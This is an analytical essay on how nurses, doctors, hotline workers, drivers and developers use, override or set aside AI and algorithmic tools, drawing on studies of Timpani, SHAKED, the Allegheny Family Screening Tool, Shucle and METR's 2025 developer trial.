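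Of the three tools, Timpani is the best documented in other sources. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed it with the software company Palantir and has introduced it at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Wired, which spoke to Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, and five nurses elsewhere. Retzloff had requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months. The software assigned her to different shifts more than half the time, often on consecutive days. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses in the AI Now study described working six shifts in a row because of Timpani.

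The nurses told Wired that they now spend more time trading shifts and appealing their schedules. They also said the software often schedules too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. Retzloff said that on some recent shifts she was the only experienced nurse in a group of five, and that her sickest patients had to wait while she helped the others with easier cases.

HCA replies that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. That may well be the formal policy, and it doesn't contradict Susan's story, because a leader can have the authority to change a schedule without the time to review it, and a nurse may not know whom to ask. HCA Healthcare (2025) promotes Timpani as a way to get the right mix of experience on each shift, and reports that it saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours after its launch at nine sites. This is a modest total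 if it covers all nine sites since 2023. If leaders used to spend some of those hours weighing nurses' requests, nurses now do part of that work themselves by arranging swaps.

The evidence has a large gap because it doesn't include how often HCA granted requests before Timpani. Nurses may have had similar complaints about schedules that people drew up by hand, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble is due to the software and how much to a shortage of staff on the payroll. Retzloff is a leader of the union National Nurses United, and the dispute has become a public campaign. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that HCA nurses planned a protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir. They claim that the real aim is to cut staffing.

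### Why the work leaves so little trace

The tools at Duke, in Finland and at HCA have little in common technically, but each produced output that nobody could use without further work.

| Tool | What it produced | What was missing | Who supplied it | What the usual records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | A risk category for each patient | Reasons to suspect sepsis, and a doctor ready to listen | Rapid response nurses | The preparation and tact behind each call |
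| Finnish robot | A weekly email with a count of errors | The location of each error, and the authority to insist on a correction | Main users and the data team | Questions answered and reminders sent |
| Timpani | A shift schedule | Shifts that suit the nurses, with enough experience on each | Nurses who swap shifts and help junior colleagues | Time spent on swaps and appeals |

The designers had usually left out the missing piece on purpose. Duke's team had reasons for not explaining the scores, and the Finnish county had a legal reason for withholding the link. Such decisions can be sensible and still create work. Design reviewers would record the decision and its justification, but to find the extra work they would also need to ask who will supply what the tool doesn't.

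Much of the work also happens outside the tool. When a nurse at Duke moves a patient to the "Screened" page, the move shows that she and the doctor have spoken, but not that she waited until the doctor was free or spent ten minutes on the chart first. Electronic record systems generally log who opens a chart, so there is probably some evidence of the reading, but someone would have to know about the habit to look for it.

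The extra work is even harder to see when it succeeds. If the nurse prepares well, the doctor treats the patient promptly and the hospital's figures improve, so the tool appears to perform well. If nurses rearrange a schedule among themselves, the result shows every shift filled but not the work of rearranging it. Organisations also tend to measure the benefit they bought the tool for. HCA counts the hours that nursing leaders save, which doesn't include the time nurses spend on swaps. Star's point about indicators applies here, and the people who choose the indicators may also be the ones whose work has become lighter.

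### Who bears the cost, and what if they are away?

Duke paid for some of the work by creating a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff, and its innovation team trained the nurses one to one during the first two weeks. The nurses still did the chart reading and the careful phone calls. In Finland the extra work fell to main users who had other jobs to do, and to a data team made up entirely of women, which fits Elish and Watkins's point about whose work organisations value. At HCA, if the nurses are right, patients are also worse off when an experienced nurse is busy supporting junior colleagues.

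The official design does not include the person who fills the gap, so it provides no replacement when she is away. The Finnish robot did not report its own failures, so the head of the data team had to check by hand that it was running. It broke down while she was on holiday, and nobody noticed for weeks. No patients were harmed, because the robot only sent reminders about paperwork. The same weakness would be far more serious with Sepsis Watch. The emergency doctors could not see the scores, so the warning would not reach them unless a nurse rang. A substitute could make the call by following the written procedure, but would not know which doctor wanted the laboratory results first or when the department was likely to be quiet.

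A similar loss can occur when a tool moves to another hospital. Duke licensed the sepsis model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. The Model Facts sheet includes sound instructions for new users to test the model on local data and to stop using it if clinical staff raise concerns, but a new hospital would also need its own staff to do the work of Duke's nurses. If it gave the scores to whoever was on duty, even an accurate model could achieve very little.

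Cutting posts can permanently remove the staff who do this extra work. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, and that their union, the New York State Nurses Association, blamed AI-powered software. A manager deciding on such a cut would normally compare the software's output with the tasks in the nurses' job descriptions. At Duke, that comparison would have included monitoring the iPad and phoning the doctor, but not reading the chart before the call.

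## When do operators leave an approved tool unused?

At Duke, nurses had to phone the emergency doctors because the doctors never saw the app. In another emergency department, doctors could open an AI tool called SHAKED themselves, but within four weeks their use of it had fallen by more than half. SHAKED combines several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Shahar Shelly developed it at Rambam Health Care Campus in Israel, according to the ynet news article *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes") (שחף, 2026). A trial registration copied by Syfrah, probably for the same system, describes software that analyses a patient's electronic record and recommends diagnoses and treatments.

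*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, an AI tool for emergency departments. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Use fell from 68 per cent to 30 per cent over the four weeks, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

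The odds of a doctor opening SHAKED also fell during a shift, by 28 per cent with each extra hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

### What 28 per cent an hour adds up to

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a doctor starts a shift with a 68 per cent chance of opening the tool. The odds are then 0.68 divided by 0.32, or about 2.13. Multiplying by 0.72 for every hour worked, and converting the result back into a chance, gives these figures:

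| Hours on shift | Odds of opening the tool | Chance of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.53 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 13% |

The calculation assumes that the evaluation's 68 per cent applies at the start of a shift, but that figure describes use at the start of the study. If it was an average over whole shifts, doctors must have used the tool more than that in their first hour. The calculation also assumes that every hour has the same effect. Replacing 0.72 with the two ends of its confidence interval gives a chance of about 4 or 32 per cent after eight hours, so 13 per cent only roughly illustrates a steep fall.

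Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but other things change during a shift. The department may fill up, or a doctor may take over patients a colleague has already diagnosed. Fatigue explains the fall over four weeks less well, because doctors are not necessarily more tired in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening.

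Some evidence supports the idea that they learned. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which Yesil interprets as doctors saving it for complex decisions. The reviewers' verdict is also compatible with the idea that they learned, since appropriate advice can still contain nothing new to a doctor.

### Opened and then set aside

Usage figures can also hide the opposite problem, in which operators open a tool but ignore it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) documents this in an American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments. The AI tools are now outdated, but few studies have followed doctors' reasoning so closely.

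In each department the radiologists made their own diagnosis first and then looked at the AI's result. The two usually differed, and none of the tools gave reasons.

Radiologists looking for lung cancer took disagreements with their AI tool seriously. The tool circled possible nodules, small spots that may be cancerous, on a CT scan. The radiologists zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One doctor found three circles around spots he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his report. When the tool's results failed to load for another patient, his colleague followed up with the technician and then reluctantly wrote her report without them.

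Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool marked many harmless scars and calcium deposits, and they generally dismissed the marks after a quick look. Unmarked images were no more useful, because a radiologist who was worried about a spot could not cancel the biopsy just because the tool had not marked it. Very few of the tool's results could therefore have changed a radiologist's decision.

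The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images at one-year intervals. The radiologists had looked forward to the tool, and in published tests it had agreed with specialists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95 per cent of cases. But it gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which they could not have justified if asked. They looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new, and usually kept their first estimate. The algorithm could have produced a map of the areas that most influenced its answer, but the hospital had not implemented that feature.

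Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: whether the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The last has little to do with the AI. When the tool circles an area without explaining why, a radiologist with a CT scan can examine it from several directions, while a single X-ray offers almost nothing further to check. The study covered only three departments, too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

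The researchers also argue that using AI without engaging with it is close to automation. That is true if doctors accept its answers blindly, but it doesn't fit most of what the researchers describe in the breast and bone-age departments, where radiologists ignored the tool and decided for themselves.

The researchers had no long-term patient outcomes, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists were right to ignore the tool. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area that the tool had left unmarked, and a colleague judged it benign after seeing new images. Following the tool might have spared the patient the second visit, but the first radiologist could not have known that.

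### Who waits for the radiologist?

In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore introduced Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a tool that analyses every chest X-ray and was meant to save patients a wait. If the tool classes an image as normal, the doctor can act immediately and a radiologist reports by the next day. If it classes the image as abnormal, a radiologist reports the same day. Doctors may depart from either route. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the 31 eligible doctors, individually or in groups.

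Doctors who were already confident at reading chest X-rays found the tool most valuable, though a manager might have expected the least confident to rely on it most. A doctor has to be able to read an X-ray to notice when the AI has misread it. The less confident doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist, and one worried about the legal consequences if both she and the AI were wrong.

The clinic's figures suggest that the cautious doctors were sensible. The team had lowered the score at which the tool flags an image so that it would miss fewer abnormalities. In a validation study at that setting, the tool caught 93.2 per cent of abnormal images, and 91.3 per cent of the images it classified as normal were normal. During ten weeks in 2025, it classified 177 of the clinic's 587 X-rays as normal. If the 91.3 per cent rate held, about 15 of those contained something it had missed. The radiologist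 would normally catch such a case a day later and the clinic could recall the patient, but a doctor who can't spot the problem herself has good reason to wait an hour or two.

The lower threshold also produced more false alarms. The tool classed the other 410 X-rays as abnormal, so the faster route was the default for only 30 per cent of patients. Doctors complained that it classed too many X-rays as abnormal, and they often waited for the radiologist before acting on an abnormal result. The tool couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so it still flagged pneumonia that was clearing up.

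Some doctors saw no problem for the tool to solve. One considered an hour and a half a reasonable wait for a report. Another ordered perhaps two chest X-rays among the 40-odd patients he saw in a day, so faster reports made little difference to him. Kuang and colleagues recruited only doctors who had used the program at least once, so these accounts exclude any who never used it.

### Advice that adds nothing

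Some doctors in the Netherlands raised a more basic objection, that there is little point in a tool that considers the same facts a doctor would and reaches the same conclusion. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) report this in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a reanalysis of interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The AI experts tended to judge a tool by its performance scores, but a high score doesn't answer this objection, because a tool that always agreed with a good doctor would score very well without ever changing a decision.

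One of the AI experts described doctors who refuse to use any tool that requires looking something up in a second system, and others who will accept the extra work if the tool helps. He imagined three men who all leave the same tool unused for different reasons. A technical change might be enough to get one of them to use it, while another might need training or persuasion. A hospital could not tell from usage figures alone which reason applied.

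Clinicians also adjusted tools to fit their patients. One said that for an unusually vigorous 80-year-old he would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This is partly an informal check of how much the prediction depends on age. If he then relies on the prediction for age 70, it becomes a risky workaround, because that prediction describes an average 70-year-old and nobody has tested whether it suits a fit 80-year-old. Mingels and colleagues interviewed too few people to show how common the practice is.

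### Using a different tool

An operator who leaves an approved AI tool unused may be using an unapproved one instead. Evidence on this is thin, and the most useful academic survey comes from mental health care. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 professionals and a survey of 278 about tools such as chatbots and automatic note-takers. About 44 per cent of survey respondents used AI daily for at least one administrative or support task, and 33 per cent used it daily for work directly involving clients. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so these figures are not estimates for the whole profession.

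Workplace rules varied widely. Twenty-two per cent of respondents said their workplace banned AI in client sessions, and another 16 per cent said the rules were unclear. A counsellor said that her workplace didn't clearly encourage AI but that "lots of people" used it privately. A psychologist's employer had banned ChatGPT and provided Microsoft Copilot instead, which the psychologist called "very inferior". A support worker used ChatGPT to translate for clients, and the interviews suggest that such translation was most useful when no interpreter was available and the worker and client might otherwise have been unable to talk.

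Johnson and colleagues conclude that people keep using AI where policy is unclear or restrictive. The interviews support this better than the survey does. Respondents who listed a ban or an unclear policy among their concerns were not significantly less likely to use AI daily, but the estimates are imprecise and the question doesn't separate bans from vague rules. The survey also didn't record which products people used, so its results can't show how many had swapped an approved tool for an unapproved one.

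The survey offers a parallel with Singapore. Respondents who doubted their ability to judge AI output had about a quarter of the odds of using AI daily with clients, though they were just as likely as others to use it daily for administrative and support tasks. Confidence seems to matter more when a mistake would reach a client directly. But the survey measured confidence and use at a single point in time, so daily use may have built the confidence rather than the other way round.

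Unapproved use also misleads managers. If staff draft letters in ChatGPT on their own phones, they will seem to have little interest in AI when managers look at the usage figures for Copilot. The employer can't check the accuracy of output it doesn't know about, and client details may end up with a company it has no agreement with.

### When is non-use sound?

The most respectable reason for leaving a tool closed is that the case is easy. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that doctors ask a colleague for a second opinion when they are particularly unsure, while the AI tools they studied gave one on every patient. Skipping the AI for a straightforward case seems to follow the same good habit, but a case can feel straightforward because the doctor has overlooked something. The lung radiologist who chased the technician valued her tool because it occasionally found things she had looked at and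 dismissed. A hospital could check whether its doctors' confidence is justified by running the tool in the background on cases where they left it closed, then having experts review any disagreements.

Some researchers want to make this kind of selection official. In a 2025 editorial, the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called for separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* outlines their three options. AI could do preparatory work before the radiologist interprets the images, or the radiologist could go first and leave tasks such as drafting the report to AI. In the third option, AI handles some routine cases alone and radiologists take the difficult ones. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review, similarly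 argues that people and AI can complement each other without constantly merging their judgements.

If Yesil is right about SHAKED, emergency doctors handled simpler decisions alone and consulted the AI on harder ones, which is almost the reverse of the editorial's third option. This makes sense for doctors who remain responsible for every patient and gain little from help with easy cases. The editorial's option saves more of the radiologist's time, but only if the hospital can reliably identify routine cases and is willing to let AI report on them alone.

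Distrusting a tool after it makes errors is reasonable for as long as the errors continue. The breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks that turned out to be harmless. The vendor had updated the tool several times in that time, so the radiologists could miss an improvement, as could the ward nurse who ignores high scores after surgery. Occasionally reviewing dismissed results would show whether the distrust was still justified. When a tool fits the work poorly, however, the operator often can't do anything about it. The doctors in Singapore could not make their tool compare old and new X-rays, so it was reasonable to set it aside for a patient with known pneumonia, and someone would need to tell the vendor about the problem.

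Lack of time is harder to judge as a reason for not using a tool. A doctor may be right that opening the tool would delay more urgent work. Part of the delay comes from having to open it, which is why Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, had its AI assistant run in the background. But time pressure has little bearing on whether a particular patient would benefit. If two similar patients arrive six hours apart and the doctor consults SHAKED only for the first, the second misses a check for a reason unrelated to her illness. She may also be seeing a more tired doctor. Leaving the tool unused is therefore easier to defend when it depends on the difficulty of the case than when it depends on the time of day, and the SHAKED figures suggest that both occurred.

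Opening the tool for every patient would not necessarily be ideal either. שחף reports that Shelly himself warned at a conference in October that doctors' ability to think without AI could atrophy, and suggested leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. Working some cases without the tool could serve a similar purpose, if someone chose those cases with patient safety in mind. Under the pattern seen in the evaluation, however, the unaided cases would fall mostly at the end of the shift.

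A doctor who leaves SHAKED closed has not seen its advice, unlike a child-welfare worker who overrides a risk score. A hazard analysis that relied on the tool to catch missed diagnoses would therefore have to account for how often doctors open it in the eighth hour of a shift, as well as how often its advice is right.

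## What do workers do when an algorithm gives the instructions?

Some AI tools give orders, and others set a default that takes effect unless somebody objects. Examples include shift-scheduling software like HCA's and software that tells warehouse staff how to pack an order. Operators can still refuse, but the refusal leaves a record and they may have to account for it. A driver's employer, for example, can see when he leaves the route on his screen. A doctor who doesn't open SHAKED, by contrast, doesn't have to explain herself, because nobody expected the tool to make the decision.

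Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about working with AI. The six doctors weighed the AI's suggestions and rejected some of them as an ordinary part of their job. The five people in the management group worked with software that assigned shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions, and they needed a reason to reject its output but not to follow it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appears, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a multinational chain, someone came in to check that the crew were following the scheduling system. One crew member said they complied for a while after being nagged, then went back to doing what they preferred.

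Software approved or refused each loan, and five bank workers had to explain the result to customers without knowing the reasons. Two of the workers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical event or a natural disaster, circumstances that the software gave workers little way to take into account.

The contrast between the doctors and the management group comes partly from the study's definitions, because the researchers classed a recommending system as a "manager" if workers had to justify departing from it. The distinction is still useful, but it depends on the workplace as much as on the software. A score that is only advice in one office could be an order in another.

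### Nothing wrong with the route

Instructions can cause trouble even when the software works properly. Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai Motor Group, carries several passengers at a time along a route that changes as new people book. Software matches the passengers, chooses the route and the order of stops, and estimates arrival times. The operator employs the drivers, whose evaluations take passengers' ratings into account.

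Suppose a vehicle has two passengers on board and the software adds a detour to collect a third. The detour delays the first two by six minutes each and saves the third a twenty-minute wait. Together the three passengers save eight minutes, but the two on board are worse off, and they can complain to the driver.

Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 Shucle drivers and found four recurring ways of dealing with the algorithm's instructions. One was to anticipate friction. When a detour appeared on the screen, one driver would start watching the passenger in the rear-view mirror to judge how badly they would react. Another was to absorb complaints. One driver said they apologised "like I'm the one who's late" because passengers might otherwise delete the app.

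Drivers also explained the route to passengers, although they had little training in how the software chose it. Some said that another person had joined the ride, which drivers can see for themselves. Another said it was the most efficient route overall, which he could only have assumed. Finally, drivers adjusted how they carried out the instructions, taking shortcuts or letting people out near the official stop instead of at it. One said that when delays built up, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time".

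The researchers call the software's decisions "operationally valid", meaning that it produced them as intended and without technical error. Judged by the goal of moving everyone efficiently, the detour needs no correction. Conflict arises because each passenger judges the trip by their own arrival time, and the driver has to answer for the detour. Much of the driver's work in handling this conflict is articulation work, and it recurs for as long as the service pools its passengers.

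The study relies on interviews and doesn't count how often drivers did any of these things. The interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the service launched in 2021, so they describe the software as it was then. The remark about speeding comes from one driver, though people rarely invent admissions that could get them into trouble. Systems of this kind use past trips to plan new ones, so a driver who regularly speeds could make an unrealistic schedule look achievable, a risk the researchers do not explore.

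### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have more formal discretion to refuse. They take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to "screen in", which means sending an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on public records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services and the courts. The score mainly estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves dropping the report.

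For part of the tool's first 17 months, some of the scores were wrong because database queries gave the model zeros for families that did have a history. Most of the scores shown were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the results with workers' decisions.

| Score shown to the worker | Share of reports screened in |
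|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation, shown by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, all other cases | around 30% |

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. When a family should have carried the mandatory label but showed a much lower score, workers screened it in about as often as they did families whose label appeared correctly. They were worse at overriding scores that were too high, and sent an investigator more than half the time when the label appeared by mistake.

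De-Arteaga and her co-authors present the drop from 66 to 57 per cent as a success for human judgement. The difference between correct and mistaken labels is somewhat larger, because the 66 per cent includes the mistaken ones. Neither figure shows what workers would have done without a label. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports overall, but the wrongly labelled families may have been riskier than average, so it is hard to say how much the label influenced workers' decisions.

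"Wrong" here means only that the score differed from the one the model would have given with the right inputs. Either score could be mistaken about the child. The investigators' decisions provide a partial check. In the 11-to-15 group, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, but they can learn about the same family history that the hotline workers had looked up.

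That history probably explains much of the result. Workers could open the original records and see what the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to do the job without a score, which made De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. A follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked there before the tool was introduced. The county may therefore lose some of its protection against faulty scores as senior staff leave.

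### What the callers told them

Statistics can't show what workers were thinking when they disagreed with a score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine of the hotline's call screeners and four supervisors.

The workers knew things that the scores didn't reflect. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another, the score was low, but they sent an investigator because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative. They also recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute. Each report adds to the family's history and can push up the next score.

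Administrators had told workers little about how the model worked, for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. Workers devised informal checks instead. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, or calculated it once without a particular relative and again with that person. This gave them a fairly good understanding of the model, with some errors. Many believed that larger families scored higher, but only additional adults raised the score, while additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the inputs.

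Withholding information from workers did not entirely prevent the problem administrators feared. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, in case this raised a family's score unfairly. This changes the score before anyone sees it, so no one needs to override it afterward.

Some disagreements were about the goal, because the model predicts removal over two years, while most workers were trying to decide whether a child was safe now. One worker pointed out that the agency's involvement increases the risk of removal, since only the agency can remove children. More accurate predictions would not resolve that objection. Administrators had chosen the two-year horizon to counterbalance workers' focus on the immediate allegation, but workers were unsure how to combine the two.

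Workers also followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team discussed overrides of the mandatory label at monthly meetings, and several workers believed there was an unstated limit on them. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". In practice, workers deferred to the score even when the rules left the decision open. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one in front of them after seeing a high score below the mandatory level, saying, "I have to recommend it."

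### The tool since then

Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use and as a support for professional judgement. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the county replaced the model in November 2018, after the glitch, and updated it again in 2019. A "high-risk protocol" now covers reports with a score above 17 and at least one child aged 16 or under. A low-risk protocol recommends no investigation when the score is low and the children are older. Workers can depart from the low-risk recommendation without a supervisor's approval, so it takes more effort to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one.

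Researchers disagree about whether the tool or the workers made decisions fairer. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers, by departing from the algorithm's scores, made racial disparities smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant to run the tool without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They estimate that it reduced the gap in screening rates between reports about Black and White children by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals from home fell by roughly half.

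Both findings could be true, since workers can improve on the algorithm's choices while the algorithm improves on what they did before. The later study has the more realistic comparison, but two of its three authors belonged to the team that built the tool. The effects it found were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applies. Workers complained that this default was the most constraining part of the system, but it may also have done the most to narrow the gap.

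An algorithm can change decisions without setting a default. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of child-protection workers, reports gains in efficiency and equity from human oversight of an algorithm.

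Opposition to the Allegheny tool has continued outside the agency. A local campaign site, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, lists critiques by civil-liberties and human-rights groups, along with Associated Press reports on scrutiny by the US Justice Department.

### Resisting being watched

Hotline workers mostly disputed what the score implied about a family, while police officers and court staff also worried about what software would reveal about them. For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, supporters of the predictive tools called them more objective and efficient than human discretion. The people expected to use the tools resisted, mainly by dragging their feet and by obscuring the data that the tools and managers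 relied on.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes Los Angeles police officers using PredPol, a program that forecast where crime was likely, and a court using a tool that assessed defendants before trial. Officers and legal professionals felt threatened because managers could use the technology to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Such resistance may have nothing to do with the accuracy of a forecast, since a more accurate model wouldn't reassure an officer who dislikes having his movements tracked.

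Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. *Algorithms in practice*, Christin's earlier comparison of courts and online newsrooms, found similar behaviour in both, including foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. Journalists do not decide who goes to jail, so the similarity suggests that people were reacting partly to being measured. Not everyone in the courts resisted. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of four large American criminal courts, cites consistent evidence that opinions on risk scores are mixed and that some court staff use them more than others.

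More recent evidence from child welfare looks less like resistance. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County and found no principled opposition to the tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, as Allegheny's workers often did. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed this to its emphasis on a family's past and its lack of context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. One possible reason for the difference is that the caseworkers saw the score as a judgement about the family, whereas the officers saw their tool as a way of judging the officers themselves.

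### One log entry, three motives

Operators depart from an algorithm's instructions for at least three reasons. They may know something that makes the instruction wrong in this case. They may be protecting a client from an instruction that is valid by the software's criteria, such as one that would make a passenger miss an appointment. Or they may be protecting themselves from a complaint, a bad rating or closer monitoring.

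Suppose an Allegheny supervisor screens out a report that the high-risk protocol would have sent to an investigator. She may know that the father who accounts for the high score has no contact with the child. Or she may accept that the risk is real but think an investigation would frighten the mother away from a treatment programme that is helping. Or caseworkers may have been complaining to her about pointless investigations, as they did to one real supervisor. In each case, the basic log entry would show that a high-risk report was screened out.

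This happens because a log measures the action against the instruction. The reason for any difference is usually missing from the system's data. If the data had shown that the father was out of the child's life, the model might not have given the high score. Sohn and colleagues note that Shucle's logs also might record a changed route or stop without the reason, which leaves the driver open to a charge of non-compliance.

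Asking for a reason helps only a little. Allegheny's supervisors must write an explanation when they override the mandatory label, but they found this tedious and doubted that anyone used the explanations. Some stopped giving feedback after getting replies that only explained why the score was right. A written reason is also work-as-disclosed, meaning what people are willing to say about their work. A supervisor might readily mention the absent father, but she is unlikely to write that she was tired of complaints. Motives can also be mixed. The driver who speeds may be thinking of both his passengers and his rating.

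Workers can also comply to protect themselves, which looks like agreement in the log. The screener who said "I have to recommend it" added one such case. If managers press for fewer overrides, workers who are mainly protecting themselves have good reason to comply. Workers who are correcting the algorithm then have to take a greater personal risk, even though the agency most needs their overrides. If the system checks only the speeding driver's route and stops, it records a trip that followed instructions and arrived nearly on time.

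## How do developers check AI-written code, and does AI make them faster?

Drivers and hotline workers receive instructions from an algorithm, whereas software developers mostly tell an AI tool what code they want and then decide whether to keep what it writes. They can also run the code to see whether it works. In a trial in early 2025, a group of very experienced developers believed AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down, even though being able to test the code should make developers good judges of whether the tool saves them time. The tools in that trial are long out of date and developers are probably faster with AI now, so the misjudgement matters more today than the slowdown does.

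### The 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

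Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour.

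Developers submitted each finished task as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another developer usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. The researchers counted any time spent on corrections after the review, so careless work would not have looked faster than it was.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

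The estimate comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast is the developer's estimate, made before the random assignment, of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so a 19 per cent slowdown means b is about 0.17. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it would have given a 34 per cent slowdown, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

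### Where did the time go?

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and a slightly larger share with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9 per cent of their time. Waiting took about 4 per cent, and one developer said he went on Twitter while he waited.

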